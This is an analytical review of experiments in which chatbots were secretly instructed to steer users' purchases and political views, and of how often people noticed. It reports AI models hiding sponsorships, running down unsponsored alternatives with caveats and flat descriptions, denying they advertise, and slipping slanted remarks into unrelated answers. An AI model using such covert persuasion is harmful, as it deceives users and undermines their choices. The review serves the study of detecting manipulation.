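The earliest of these experiments took place in January 2024 and used OpenAI's GPT-4. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), people in the UK chatted for up to ten minutes with a shopping assistant called ReadMentorAI. The 528 participants who passed the initial checks then chose between two Haruki Murakami novels, *Norwegian Wood* and *Kafka on the Shore*, in a hypothetical purchase. The researchers picked books by the same author, with similar prices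 and ratings, so that few people would start with a strong preference.

For about half of the participants, the system prompt told the assistant to promote *Norwegian Wood*, and for the rest, *Kafka on the Shore*. The assistant had to stress the favoured book's strengths, gently point out the other's weaknesses, make it hard to guess which one the seller preferred, and stay truthful.

One participant told the assistant that they mostly liked fantasy and crime novels. *Kafka on the Shore*, in which cats talk and fish rain from the sky, was the natural recommendation, and an assistant told to sell it could have recommended it immediately. This assistant had been told to sell *Norwegian Wood*, a realistic love story. It admitted that a fantasy reader might lean towards *Kafka*, but asked whether it wasn't exciting to try other genres. The participant agreed, and the assistant recommended *Norwegian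 Wood* to suit their "adventurous spirit". The participant then asked whether *Kafka* was part of a series, which they would have liked. The assistant correctly said that it wasn't, and added that *Norwegian Wood* had a clearer ending. The participant called this a compelling argument and thanked the assistant for its help.

At the end, the researchers asked participants whether they felt that ReadMentorAI had been trying to influence their choice towards a particular book. About 61% said yes, and 96% of those correctly named the book, so about 59% of all participants both noticed the steering and identified the book. The paper also gives a figure of 78.4% for correct guesses, but this isn't a detection rate because it counts half of those who said no as correct, assuming they would have guessed the right book half the time.

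The steering also worked. Werner and colleagues estimate that about 36% of participants would have chosen the other book if the assistant had promoted that one instead. Each person met only one version of the assistant, so the estimate comes from comparing the two groups. To illustrate with invented numbers, if 68% chose *Norwegian Wood* when the assistant promoted it and 32% chose it when the assistant promoted *Kafka*, the assistant's instructions would have decided the choice of at least 36 people in every 100. The steering also influenced people who noticed it, though seemingly less than it influenced the others. The evidence for that difference is weak (p = 0.09, where researchers usually want a value below 0.05).

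Almost four in ten of these participants missed the steering, even though they had several advantages over an ordinary shopper. Before the chat, they read that the assistant represented a seller who would rather sell some books than others. They could win £2 by answering the questions about steering correctly. They had only two books to keep track of, and the assistant named the favoured one about 15 times per conversation and the other about 9 times.

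Some of the 61% may have been guessing. Every assistant in the experiment was steering, so we don't know how often people would have wrongly reported steering by a neutral one. A warning about the seller's preferences probably also makes people more likely to report it. Werner and colleagues argue that they lost nothing by leaving out a neutral assistant, because its results would have fallen between those of the two steering assistants. That is reasonable for which book people chose, but it doesn't address whether they noticed the steering. GPT-4 is also several generations old. The 61% is best treated as an early estimate from favourable conditions.

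### Recognising a brand but not an advertisement

Shoppers expect to hear about products, but *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested people who were using a chatbot for other things. An academic journal later published the study as *Ads that Talk Back*.

The researchers built a chatbot that worked rather like an online advertising platform, although nobody had paid for the ads. A language model identified the topic of the conversation and inferred a profile of the user, including age, occupation and interests. The system then randomly picked one of ten products for that topic and prompted the chatbot to mention it "subtly and smoothly" in a positive light, with a link whenever possible.

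The 179 participants, all in the US, thought they were assessing the chatbot's personality. They used it for everyday tasks, such as planning a group event or drafting a cover letter, then for a task of their own and three minutes of free use. One group had a chatbot without ads, another had one with unlabelled ads, and a third had one that put a blue "Sponsored" link in the bottom right corner of each reply containing an ad. About half of each group used GPT-4o and the rest used the older GPT-3.5, which left only about 30 people for each combination.

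The ads averaged almost eight per conversation. When asked whether the chatbot had mentioned any products or brands, between 67% and 88% of participants in the groups with ads said it had. Fewer recognised the mentions as advertising, but the paper gives no percentage. Two of the researchers, Tang and Shin (2026), write in *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* that most participants did not recognise that the chatbot was manipulating them. That may well be right, but without a count it is less useful than the figures for brands.

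People can remember a brand without noticing that the chatbot was steering them, because chatbots without sponsors mention brands too. One participant noticed that the chatbot had recommended Coursera and LinkedIn, but assumed it chose them because they were popular and trustworthy places to learn. Another, who was writing a story, noticed a mention of Marvel and thought it was relevant. Some people thought better of the chatbot because of its advertising links, which they mistook for references. One said that the chatbot "seemed to pull information from credible sources". These people had seen the product's name, the best clue available, but had a harmless explanation for it, so what Friestad and Wright call a change of meaning did not occur.

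Tang and Shin advise users to be more suspicious of little-known products than of famous ones. But their own chatbot also advertised famous brands, including Nike, and a user who followed this advice would have been less suspicious of those.

Participants did object when an ad spoiled their work. One asked for help with a cover letter and reported the response as problematic after the chatbot inserted a passage about making classroom materials with Canva, a design tool. About 18 people asked the chatbot about the advertising, and many wanted it to stop. One who had seen the same company mentioned three times asked whether the chatbot was a "spokesbot". Another complained that the chatbot had said no when asked whether it was advertising for money.

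About half of the participants shown labelled ads missed the label. Tang and colleagues report that 27 noticed the "Sponsored" link, 4 clicked on it and 29 did neither. Those figures add up to 60, although the groups with labels contained 58 people, and another passage gives the number of clicks as three. These discrepancies are too small to change the result. The researchers copied the style of labels on existing search ads to test whether it would be enough in a chat, and did not try to find the best possible label.

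Labelling the ads seems to have lowered people's opinions of the chatbot. People who used GPT-4o with unlabelled ads rated it as more credible and helpful than those who used it with labelled ads or no ads. Participants felt most positive about the advertised products when GPT-4o had mentioned them without a label, and most negative when GPT-3.5 had done so without a label. Perhaps GPT-4o, the better model, fitted the ads more neatly into its replies, but with groups of only 30 the evidence for this is weak.

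About a third of participants thought they could tell whether a chatbot had instructions to advertise, about a third thought they couldn't, and the rest said it would depend on the situation. The experiment did not test whether the ads changed what anyone bought.

### Five versions of a bookshop

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured both what people chose and whether they noticed the promotion in a much larger experiment, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They recruited 2,012 people in the US who regularly read e-books and asked each to pick a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants believed they would receive the book they picked.

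The software marked a fifth of the books that each person saw as sponsored, at random. The sponsored books were therefore no better or worse than the others on average, and somebody who chose without any influence would pick one about 20% of the time. Each participant used one of five versions of the shop, with about 400 people in each:

- Search: an ordinary search page listed ten books at a time, with two sponsored books at the top and no label.
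- Neutral chat: a chatbot suggested five books at a time. The sponsored one came first, but all five had their original catalogue descriptions.
- Persuasive chat: the chatbot wrote its own descriptions. Its system prompt told it to push the sponsored book strongly and never to reveal the sponsorship.
- Labelled chat: the chatbot had the same instruction to push, but participants learned beforehand that it would promote some books, and each of those carried a "Sponsored" label.
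- Covert chat: the prompt told the chatbot to promote the sponsored book without arousing suspicion and to keep its descriptions similar in length.

The researchers divided the participants in each chat version among five models: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235B. Afterwards, they asked all the participants if they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes picked the books they thought were favoured from a list of everything the shop had recommended to them.

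| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed bias | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chat | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Persuasive chat | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Labelled chat | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Covert chat | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

Detection accuracy measures both whether people noticed bias and how accurately they identified the sponsored books. People who noticed no bias score zero. Those who did score the percentage of the books they named that were sponsored, so someone who names three books, one of them sponsored, scores 33%. The average is roughly the share of people who noticed bias multiplied by their average accuracy. In the persuasive chat, 22.3% noticed bias and their average accuracy was 80.1%, which gives 17.9%. This figure is close to the share of people who found the sponsored books, but not exactly the same.

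Detection accuracy was low mainly because few people noticed anything. In the chat versions, those who noticed usually named the right books, with an average accuracy of 87% in the labelled chat and 68% in the covert one. In the search version, people who reported bias did hardly better than chance: on average, 24% of the books they named were correct, compared with the 20% expected from naming books at random. Some of these people had probably noticed something other than the sponsorship, such as too many thrillers.

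The share of people choosing a sponsored book was 22.4% with a search page and 26.8% with a chatbot, a difference that could be chance. Instructing the chatbot to persuade raised the share by another 34 percentage points. Fewer than a quarter of participants noticed any bias, far below the 61% in the Murakami experiment, where people knew about the seller's interest and could win money for a correct answer.

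Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the five models, but they had only about 80 people per model in each version. In the covert chat, the share of people who chose a sponsored book ranged from 29% with DeepSeek v3.2 to 51% with Gemini 3 Pro. All five models could clearly persuade people, but the experiment was too small to show that they were equally persuasive.

### When the shop labels or hides the promotion

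In the labelled chat, 55.5% of participants still chose a sponsored book, 5.7 points lower than in the persuasive chat. This difference could be chance, since the data fit anything from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about 4. The label and warning may have helped somewhat, but they clearly did not bring the figure down to the level of the neutral chat. Participants received both together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

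Only 39.9% of these participants reported any bias, even though they had read that the chatbot would promote some books and each of those books was labelled "Sponsored". Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the label but didn't connect it with their judgement of the chatbot. Alternatively, participants may have known about the promotion but not considered it bias, because the shop had been open about it. Participants were asked about bias and not about sponsorship, so the 39.9% may understate how many understood that the chatbot was promoting books.

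The covert chat persuaded fewer people than the persuasive chat did, and fewer people noticed its bias. Salvi and colleagues regard this result as the most worrying, because people noticed bias almost as rarely as in the versions without persuasion, yet many still followed the chatbot. Compared with the neutral chat, the persuasive chat raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 34 percentage points and the share noticing bias by 12. The covert chat raised these shares by 14 and 4 points. In both cases, roughly three more people chose a sponsored book for each additional person who noticed bias.

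On these figures, the chatbots became less noticeable mostly by persuading less. The ratio is rough, because the 4-point rise in noticing could be due to chance. An operator worried about complaints might still accept fewer sales if fewer customers became suspicious.

The comparisons with the labelled and covert chats also span two separate rounds of the experiment. Salvi and colleagues ran the search, neutral and persuasive versions from 19 to 26 January 2026 and the labelled and covert ones from 9 to 11 February. They recruited participants the same way both times, but January participants could not be assigned to the February versions. The second round also coincided with the start of OpenAI's ad test, and the publicity may have made the later participants more alert. That could explain a little of why more people noticed the promotion in the labelled chat, but not why fewer noticed it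 in the covert chat, since publicity would have increased noticing there too.

### Would people pay to keep the book?

Salvi and colleagues offered everyone $1 in place of the book to test whether participants cared which one they got. If they didn't, and had clicked on whatever the chatbot praised, the high share of sponsored choices might mean little. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, and the differences between the five versions could be due to chance. Participants in all five were also about equally confident that their book was a good fit. The people a chatbot had steered therefore did not feel they had chosen badly, so they lacked one possible reason to be suspicious.

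The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored, and let participants choose between the book and the dollar again:

| Version | Kept the book at first | Kept it after the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Neutral chat | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Persuasive chat | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Labelled chat | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Covert chat | 38.2% | 33.0% |

The change in the search version could be chance, but the falls in the four chat versions are statistically significant. In the persuasive chat, 26 of the roughly 152 people who had kept their book now took the money, or about one in six, while five people switched from the money to the book. The fall was just as large in the labelled chat, although those participants had known about the promotion from the start. This supports the idea that many of them hadn't understood what the label implied about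 the chatbot's advice.

Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots really convinced people, since participants kept the book about as often with persuasion as without it, and most stood by it even after the explanation. The test is weaker evidence than that conclusion suggests, because most people did not value their choice highly. The average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, yet more than 60% of participants in every version preferred a single dollar. The table also includes people who had chosen an unsponsored book and so had less reason to reconsider. The explanation may therefore have changed more minds among those who had followed the chatbot's advice than the averages suggest.

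Participants also risked little by following that advice, because every sponsored book was among the five closest matches to their request and was seldom a bad choice. The woman with the cat risked more. She might be more careful with $189 than with a free e-book, or she might trust her own judgement less and rely on the assistant more.

Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that their shop left out the costs and competing considerations of a real purchase, and that they tested one kind of product in one session. People might grow more suspicious or more trusting over repeated visits. Choosing the sponsored books at random may have made persuasion harder, because a real advertiser could promote the book most likely to appeal to each customer.

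Other features of the experiment probably made persuasion easier. The researchers asked participants not to look up the books online, which removed one of the simplest ways to check a recommendation. The prompt for the persuasive chat was also unusually forceful. It told the chatbot to push sponsors as strongly as it could, whereas the flight-booking prompt in Wu and colleagues' experiment only suggested favouring them.

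### Faint praise for the other books

Salvi and colleagues also studied how the chatbots persuaded people. They listed eleven tactics, six that make a book sound better and five that make it sound worse. They then used three language models to check for these tactics in every book description from the 1,207 persuasive, labelled and covert chats. They counted a tactic as present only if all three models found it. On a test sample of 75 descriptions, the results agreed closely with the judgements of two human researchers.

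In the persuasive chat, the chatbot rarely lied outright. Demonstrably false claims in a book's favour were only 3 percentage points more common for sponsored books than for the others. Plausible claims that could not be confirmed from the catalogue, such as that critics consider a book essential reading, were 43 points more common. Superlatives and emotional language were 96 points more common, so the chatbot used them for nearly every sponsored book and hardly any other.

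The chatbots also ran down the alternatives. They added caveats or warnings to the unsponsored books, a tactic that the researchers call active hedging, or described them so flatly that nobody would want to read them (understated description). The covert chat used these tactics less:

| Difference between sponsored and other books | Persuasive chat | Covert chat |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to the user's own tastes | 65 points more often | 33 points more often |
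| Given caveats or warnings | 55 points less often | 38 points less often |
| Described flatly | 42 points less often | 8 points less often |
| Length of description | 67 words longer | 29 words longer |

To find out which tactics went with successful persuasion, the researchers fitted an equation to the conversations. In simplified form, it is:

chance of choosing a sponsored book = α + β₁Δ₁ + β₂Δ₂ + … + β₁₁Δ₁₁

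Each Δ measures how unevenly the chatbot used one tactic in a conversation. It is 0 if the chatbot treated sponsored and unsponsored books alike, and 1 if it used the tactic in every case where doing so helped the sponsored books and in no others. Each β is the change in the chance of choosing a sponsored book as Δ goes from 0 to 1. The full equation also adjusts for the model and the version of the shop.

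Hedging had the largest clear effect, at 20.9 percentage points, followed by flat descriptions at 18.9 and appeals to the user's tastes at 11.8. None of the other kinds of praise had a clear link with choice. Suppose a chatbot suggests one sponsored book and four others, and adds a caveat to two of the four. Its Δ for hedging is 0.5, so the equation predicts that the user is about 10 percentage points more likely to choose the sponsored book than if the chatbot had added no caveats.

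Talking down the other books predicted choices better than praising the sponsored one. This doesn't show that praise is useless, because the chatbots used superlatives for almost every sponsored book, which left hardly any conversations without them for comparison. The chatbots also chose their tactics in response to what each user wrote, and some users may have both prompted more hedging and been easier to persuade. When the researchers controlled for length and writing style, the estimates for hedging and flat descriptions shrank and fell just short of statistical significance.

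Still, the pattern helps explain what users overlook. People wary of advertising look for too much enthusiasm about a product. One of the researchers' examples of hedging, "Well-written, though some readers found the pacing slow", sounds like an honest opinion and describes a book that nobody is promoting. A reader who noticed it might trust the chatbot more for being willing to criticise. A flat description, like any omission, is even harder to notice.

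The results from the covert chat, in which the prompt told the chatbots to avoid suspicion, are consistent with this explanation. The gap in hedging shrank by less than a third, while the gap in appeals to the user's tastes shrank by half. The gap in flat descriptions almost closed, but the prompt had also asked for descriptions of similar length, so this may be weak evidence of what users notice. The researchers did not ask participants which sentences had made them suspicious, and an experiment that did would be a better test.

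The woman's shopping assistant called the Pell "a more basic alternative". If people choose vacuum cleaners the way they choose novels, that description may have done as much to sell the Tarn as all the praise, and she had less reason to suspect it.

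## Whether people notice a chatbot pushing a viewpoint

A chatbot can push an opinion the way the shopping assistant pushed the Tarn, by choosing which facts to mention and how warmly to describe them. But an opinion has no brand name or price, so a user who vaguely suspects steering has less concrete evidence of it. Researchers have studied this with writing assistants, political chatbots and, in 2026, an assistant that people used for about three months.

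### A writing assistant with an opinion

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people in the US to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had a writing assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested text they could accept or ignore as they typed. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue to half of these people that social media is good for society and to the other half that it is bad.

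People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue in their posts that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. The assistants also changed people's opinions. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone.

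Raters judged that 86% of a sample of the full sentences the assistant suggested argued its assigned side. When the researchers asked participants whether the suggestions were "reasonable and balanced", only 10% of those whose opinion the assistant shared noticed the imbalance. Among those whose opinion it opposed, 30% noticed, and more than half still called the suggestions reasonable and balanced.

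So people seem to notice a slant partly because they disagree with it. An argument they would have made themselves sounds like common sense, which suggests that a chatbot could strengthen people's existing views with little risk of being noticed. The true gap may be smaller than 10% versus 30%, though, because participants reported their original opinion only after writing, and the assistant had slightly affected what they reported. Some people it had persuaded were probably counted as having agreed with it from the start.

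Several of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, later ran two more experiments with 2,582 people, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. On a five-point scale, those whose assistant favoured testing ended up nearly half a point closer to that position than people who wrote without help. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words. People who instead read the same arguments as a list before writing changed their views less.

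In the other experiment, the researchers measured participants' opinions weeks beforehand, so they didn't have to rely on people's memories. The 1,097 participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, and again their opinions moved towards the assistant's side. Most people who saw the biased suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, and most denied that the assistant had influenced them. Telling participants about the bias didn't reduce the shift.

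Steering may be unusually hard to notice when an AI helps someone write. A person who types half a sentence and accepts the AI's ending may not be able to tell later whose idea it was. In a conversation, the user can at least see which words came from the chatbot.

### Chatbots with a party line

For *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues recruited 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, and had each one talk with a conservative, liberal or neutral chatbot based on GPT-3.5. The conservative version had hidden instructions to respond as a "radical right US Republican" but to avoid words such as "Republican" and "conservative", and the liberal version had equivalent instructions.

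Participants used the chatbot for two tasks. In one, they learned about obscure policies, such as covenant marriage (which has stricter grounds for divorce) and the Lacey Act of 1900 (which combats illegal trade in wildlife and plants). In the other, they played a mayor dividing leftover money among public safety, schools, welfare and veterans. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the chatbot and made a final decision.

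Members of both parties moved towards the chatbot's side, even when that side opposed their own. After talking to the conservative chatbot, Democrats cut the share for schools by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. The liberal chatbot won no more support for liberal policies than the neutral one did, apparently because the neutral one had already made them attractive.

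At the end of the study, Fisher and colleagues asked participants whether the models they had used were biased in any way. Of those who had used a biased chatbot, 54% answered "likely yes" or "definitely yes", and the figure was the same for Democrats and Republicans. They did not ask participants which side the chatbot had favoured, so the figure doesn't show how many could identify the direction of the bias.

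The experiment also included a neutral chatbot. The paper doesn't report how many people wrongly called it biased, but the number can be worked out from the appendix. There, 195 people are counted as having judged their chatbot correctly, and 101 of them had a biased one. The other 94 must have called the neutral chatbot unbiased. Since 111 people used the neutral chatbot, the remaining 17, or 15%, reported bias that the researchers had not put there. That is well below the 54% who noticed bias in the biased chatbots, so people were responding to something real in those chatbots, not just inclined to report bias.

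The other 46% may have missed the bias because all three versions of the chatbot used much the same persuasion techniques, according to a language model that labelled the budget conversations. The versions differed in which aspects of the budget they stressed. The conservative version talked about safety and the sacrifices of veterans, and the liberal one about fairness and vulnerable residents. A user looking for manipulative rhetoric would have found about as much in the neutral version. In the policy task, people also mostly used the chatbot to look up information. About 81% of them began by asking what the policy was, and few asked for the chatbot's opinion.

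People who reported noticing the bias shifted their views toward the chatbot's about as far as people who didn't, although the groups were too small to rule out a moderate difference. The two groups may also have differed in other ways, because noticing was not randomly assigned.

Fisher and colleagues suggest that AI education could be a more robust solution than changing the models. In their study, Democrats who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about AI than most people changed their views less on policies that conservatives support (p = 0.01). Two results in the budget task were in the same direction but borderline (p = 0.08 and 0.09). With two parties, two kinds of policy and four budget lines, there were at least a dozen possible tests for such an effect, and chance alone would produce about one result below 0.1. Three such results are mildly encouraging but weak support for the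 suggestion, especially since the more knowledgeable Democrats were also younger. In the interviews by Shi and colleagues, self-rated knowledge of AI had no clear relationship with noticing manipulative replies.

### Hidden objectives in personal advice

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people hypothetical personal problems to discuss with GPT-4o. Some participants chose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and a place to buy clothes online. Others decided how to handle low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful products included one that probably didn't exist and one with a low initial price but an expensive subscription. The harmful ways of coping included self-blame.

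One version of the chatbot tried to help. A second had a hidden objective, set by a prompt that awarded it points for moving the user towards a particular harmful option. A third had the same objective and a list of psychological tactics, such as charm, guilt and false urgency.

In the emotional problems, people switched to a harmful option in about 42% of cases with either manipulative version and 13% with the helpful one. In the financial problems, they did so in about 60% of cases with the manipulative versions. For the helpful version, the paper reports 28% in its results and 36% in its abstract, but the gap is large either way.

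Sabour and colleagues never asked participants whether the chatbot had a hidden motive. They counted how many people brought it up in their written feedback:

| Chatbot | Financial problems | Emotional problems |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 0% | 2.5% |
| Hidden objective | 13.2% | 8.1% |
| Hidden objective and tactics | 28.9% | 9.7% |

People can have suspicions without writing them down, so these percentages are a minimum and can't be compared with the 54% who said yes to a direct question about bias. Comparisons within the table are more informative. In the financial problems, the list of tactics roughly doubled the number of people who mentioned a hidden motive, from about 5 to about 11, but it didn't lead more people to switch to a harmful option. If that result held in a larger sample, a company that wanted to steer its customers would do better to give its chatbot a goal without sales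 techniques.

The differences in the emotional problems could be due to chance. People would plausibly notice less there, since they can't check advice to vent at a friend against a figure, the way a shopper can check a subscription against a stated budget. But these participants were discussing someone else's invented problem, and they might have been more critical of advice about a real friendship.

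### Eight weeks with a quiet advocate

In all of these experiments, the researchers chose the subject and the participant discussed it for a few minutes. Outside an experiment, people mostly ask chatbots about other things. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when a chatbot can push a viewpoint only when a relevant subject comes up.

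They built their own general-purpose assistant, which could search the web, hold spoken conversations and generate images. It ran on two recent models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota by email, and asked those who already used an AI to bring a file of their preferences from it, so that the new assistant would know them. For four weeks, participants got used to the assistant. The researchers then divided 3,160 of them at random into three groups for eight weeks:

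- Stealth (1,422 people): the assistant quietly argued against the person's existing view of universal basic income.
- Control (1,106 people): the assistant had no such instruction.
- Open persuasion (632 people): the assistant had no such instruction, but in the final survey a chatbot openly argued against the person's view in a single conversation.

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. The researchers chose it because few Americans have firm views on it and it is relevant to many everyday conversations about jobs, money and AI. AI companies also have some interest in it as a response to unemployment caused by their products. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chairs a non-profit that has studied guaranteed income.

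Under a hidden instruction, the assistant was to mention UBI in passing when a conversation touched on subjects such as work, taxes or poverty, and add one or two sentences for or against it. It could do this at most once per conversation, and only if a natural opening came up. Someone who asked for help with a budget after losing a job might get the budget, followed by a remark that a basic income would help people through such shocks, or that it would cost too much. Another model checked these remarks, and if it judged one in a closing paragraph to be forced, the software deleted that paragraph before the participant saw it.

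The assistant had few chances to push its viewpoint on UBI, which came up in about 3.4% of the stealth group's more than 92,000 conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered the topic. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and put suggested topics about money and the economy on the home page. By the end, 60% of the stealth group had had at least one conversation that mentioned UBI. But only 44% had heard the assistant argue its assigned side by the time the final survey opened, because some of its remarks, especially those against UBI, were hedged or began by praising the policy.

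### How much people moved and how much they noticed

Velez and colleagues report their results in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers spread around the average. The unit allows comparisons between questions on which people vary by different amounts:

| Change compared with people who had no persuasion | Eight weeks of stealth | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to UBI, towards the side argued | 0.034 | 0.36 |
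| Agreement that the assistant was trying to persuade them | 0.128 | 1.55 |
| Agreement that the assistant or conversation felt biased | 0.120 | 1.28 |

On the five-point attitude scale, 0.034 standard deviations is about a twentieth of a point, and 0.36 is about half a point. The researchers also considered a hypothetical vote on paying every adult citizen $1,500 a month. One open conversation would have changed the result by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of stealth persuasion would have changed it by one point, though the true effect could easily be zero.

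If answers follow a bell curve, a standard formula turns such numbers into something easier to picture:

share of the comparison group below the average persuaded person = Φ(d)

Here d is the change, measured in standard deviations, and Φ gives the share of a bell curve below d. With no effect, d is 0 and the share is 50%. The average person in the stealth group agreed more strongly than about 55% of the control group that the assistant was trying to persuade them. For open persuasion, the figure is about 94%. These percentages are approximate because answers on a five-point scale only roughly follow a bell curve.

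We can't tell from either unit how many people noticed. The rise in the stealth group was 0.131 points on a five-point scale. If everyone else's answers stayed the same, that average could come from 13 in every 100 people moving up one step, such as from "neither agree nor disagree" to "somewhat agree", or from about three in every 100 moving from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The first would mean that many users felt a vague unease, while the second would mean that a few had worked out what was going on. So the result can't be compared with the 54% in Fisher and colleagues' experiment.

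The average also includes people who never encountered UBI and so had nothing to notice. If the entire rise came from the 60% who did encounter it, the rise among them would be about 0.2 standard deviations, still far below 1.55.

The stealth group was also slightly less willing to recommend the assistant to a friend or keep using it (0.113 standard deviations lower on each measure). Velez and colleagues conclude that a company that steered users covertly could drive some of them away, but their evidence is suggestive at best. They added these questions, along with the ones about bias and persuasion, late in the study and treat them as exploratory. After a correction for asking several questions at once, each of the four results only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049).

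The stealth group's behavior showed no sign of a backlash, since they trusted the assistant as much as the others did and sent about as many messages. But participants earned $4 for every week with at least ten conversations, which gave them a reason to continue that ordinary users don't have. The stealth group may also have liked the assistant less simply because its remarks about UBI were irrelevant, and not because they wondered who wanted those remarks there.

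### Whether persuasion can be effective and unnoticed

Velez and colleagues conclude that it may be hard for a company to persuade people without their noticing if it changes only a chatbot's instructions. To persuade more people, the chatbot would have to raise the company's subject more often or argue harder, and either would make the attempt easier to notice.

Their figures fit this view surprisingly well. Dividing the change in "trying to persuade" by the change in attitude gives:

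stealth: 0.128 / 0.034 ≈ 3.8
open persuasion: 1.55 / 0.36 ≈ 4.3

Steering covertly made the assistant less noticeable and less persuasive by roughly the same factor. The covert chat in the bookshop experiment showed a similar pattern. I would not rely on the exact ratios, because the true stealth effect on attitudes could be anywhere from about zero to 0.069, and people in one study rated an assistant they had used for weeks, while people in the other rated a chat they had just finished.

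The comparison also leaves out the most important case, in which an assistant quietly slants a long conversation about UBI itself. In the open conversation, the chatbot stuck to UBI and argued at length, while in the stealth group the sentences that named UBI came to about 54 words per conversation.

In a pilot, the same researchers paid participants during the first four weeks to discuss social media with the assistant. For some people, the assistant had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health and never to disclose its slant, while for the rest it gave a balanced account. The slanted version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the effect of the stealth remarks about UBI. The shift was 0.10 three weeks later and had almost vanished after nine weeks. Velez and colleagues regard this test as similar to open persuasion because participants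 had been told what to discuss, although the assistant was hiding its purpose. They report no ratings of whether participants noticed the slant.

The shorter experiments do have such ratings, which suggest that a slant can sway people even though many of them don't notice it. Almost half of those who used Fisher and colleagues' biased chatbots didn't notice the bias, and most of the people whose writing assistant was slanted thought it was balanced. Those experiments used much older models, and newer ones could hide a slant better or argue so well that people become suspicious.

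The conclusion therefore holds best for subjects that users rarely bring up. On those subjects, the lack of openings protected people more than their own alertness did, since four in ten of the stealth group never encountered UBI. Velez and colleagues estimate a small shift, 0.068 standard deviations, among people who received an argument for the assigned side because of the instruction. People whose earlier conversations had suggested more openings received over twice as many such arguments, but the effect on them was no larger. A sentence or two at the end of an answer about something else is a weak argument, whether or not the user notices it.

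Some features of the study probably made people more likely to notice. Participants knew they were in an experiment, and the consent form said they might encounter persuasive information. The control group read the same form, so this can't explain the difference between the groups by itself, but it may have made people readier to interpret an odd remark as persuasion. For nearly everyone in the stealth group, the assistant also had instructions to argue against the person's own view whenever it raised UBI. People who used Jakesch and colleagues' writing assistant were more likely to notice a slant when it opposed their opinion.

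Other features of the study limit how far the result applies to a determined company. The instruction was deliberately restrained, and the researchers changed only the system prompt, whereas a developer could train a model to be more persuasive. They also tested only one issue, and they expect smaller effects on more polarised issues, where opinions are firmer. But a company could tilt answers on many subjects in the same political direction. This would give it far more chances to influence users, though outsiders would also have more chances to catch it by sending the same questions repeatedly and comparing the answers.

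### When the user brings up the subject

The shopping assistant can always promote a product without changing the subject. The woman with the cat asked about vacuum cleaners, so it could praise the Tarn in its first reply. A remark about UBI in an answer about household budgets changes the subject slightly, and people noticed Grok pushing a viewpoint because it changed the subject much more crudely.

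She also had no loyalty to the Pell, whereas the people talking to the stealth assistant usually already held the view it argued against. And she could buy the Tarn within minutes, before the effect of the conversation faded. These differences may help explain why one session in the covert version of Salvi and colleagues' bookshop changed many people's choices, while eight weeks of remarks about UBI barely changed opinions.

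Some political conversations are more like shopping than like the UBI experiment. A person who asks a chatbot which candidate to vote for has raised the subject, expects a name and may act on the answer soon. Such requests are rare. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. At that rate, a billion conversations would still include 100,000 such requests, and a chatbot that favored a candidate could promote that candidate without changing the subject.

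## What a detection rate means, and whether noticing protects

Published figures for how many people detect a chatbot's steering run from 9.5%, in the covert version of the bookshop, to 61%, in the choice between two Murakami novels. The 61% is the share of people who said yes to a question about steering, while the 9.5% is a score that also depends on whether people picked out the right books. The share who said yes in the covert bookshop was 14.6%, which is still far below 61%, partly because of how the researchers asked.

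### How the question changes the answer

| How people reported steering | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, after reading that the seller had an interest | Murakami novels | 61% said yes |
| Yes or no, without such a notice | Bookshop, persuasive chat | 22.3% said yes |
| Yes or no, then picking out the favoured books | Bookshop, persuasive chat | Score of 17.9% |
| A scale that included "likely yes" and "definitely yes" | Biased political chatbots | 54% chose one of these two |
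| Written comments that nobody had prompted | Financial advice with a hidden objective | 13.2% or 28.9% mentioned a hidden motive |

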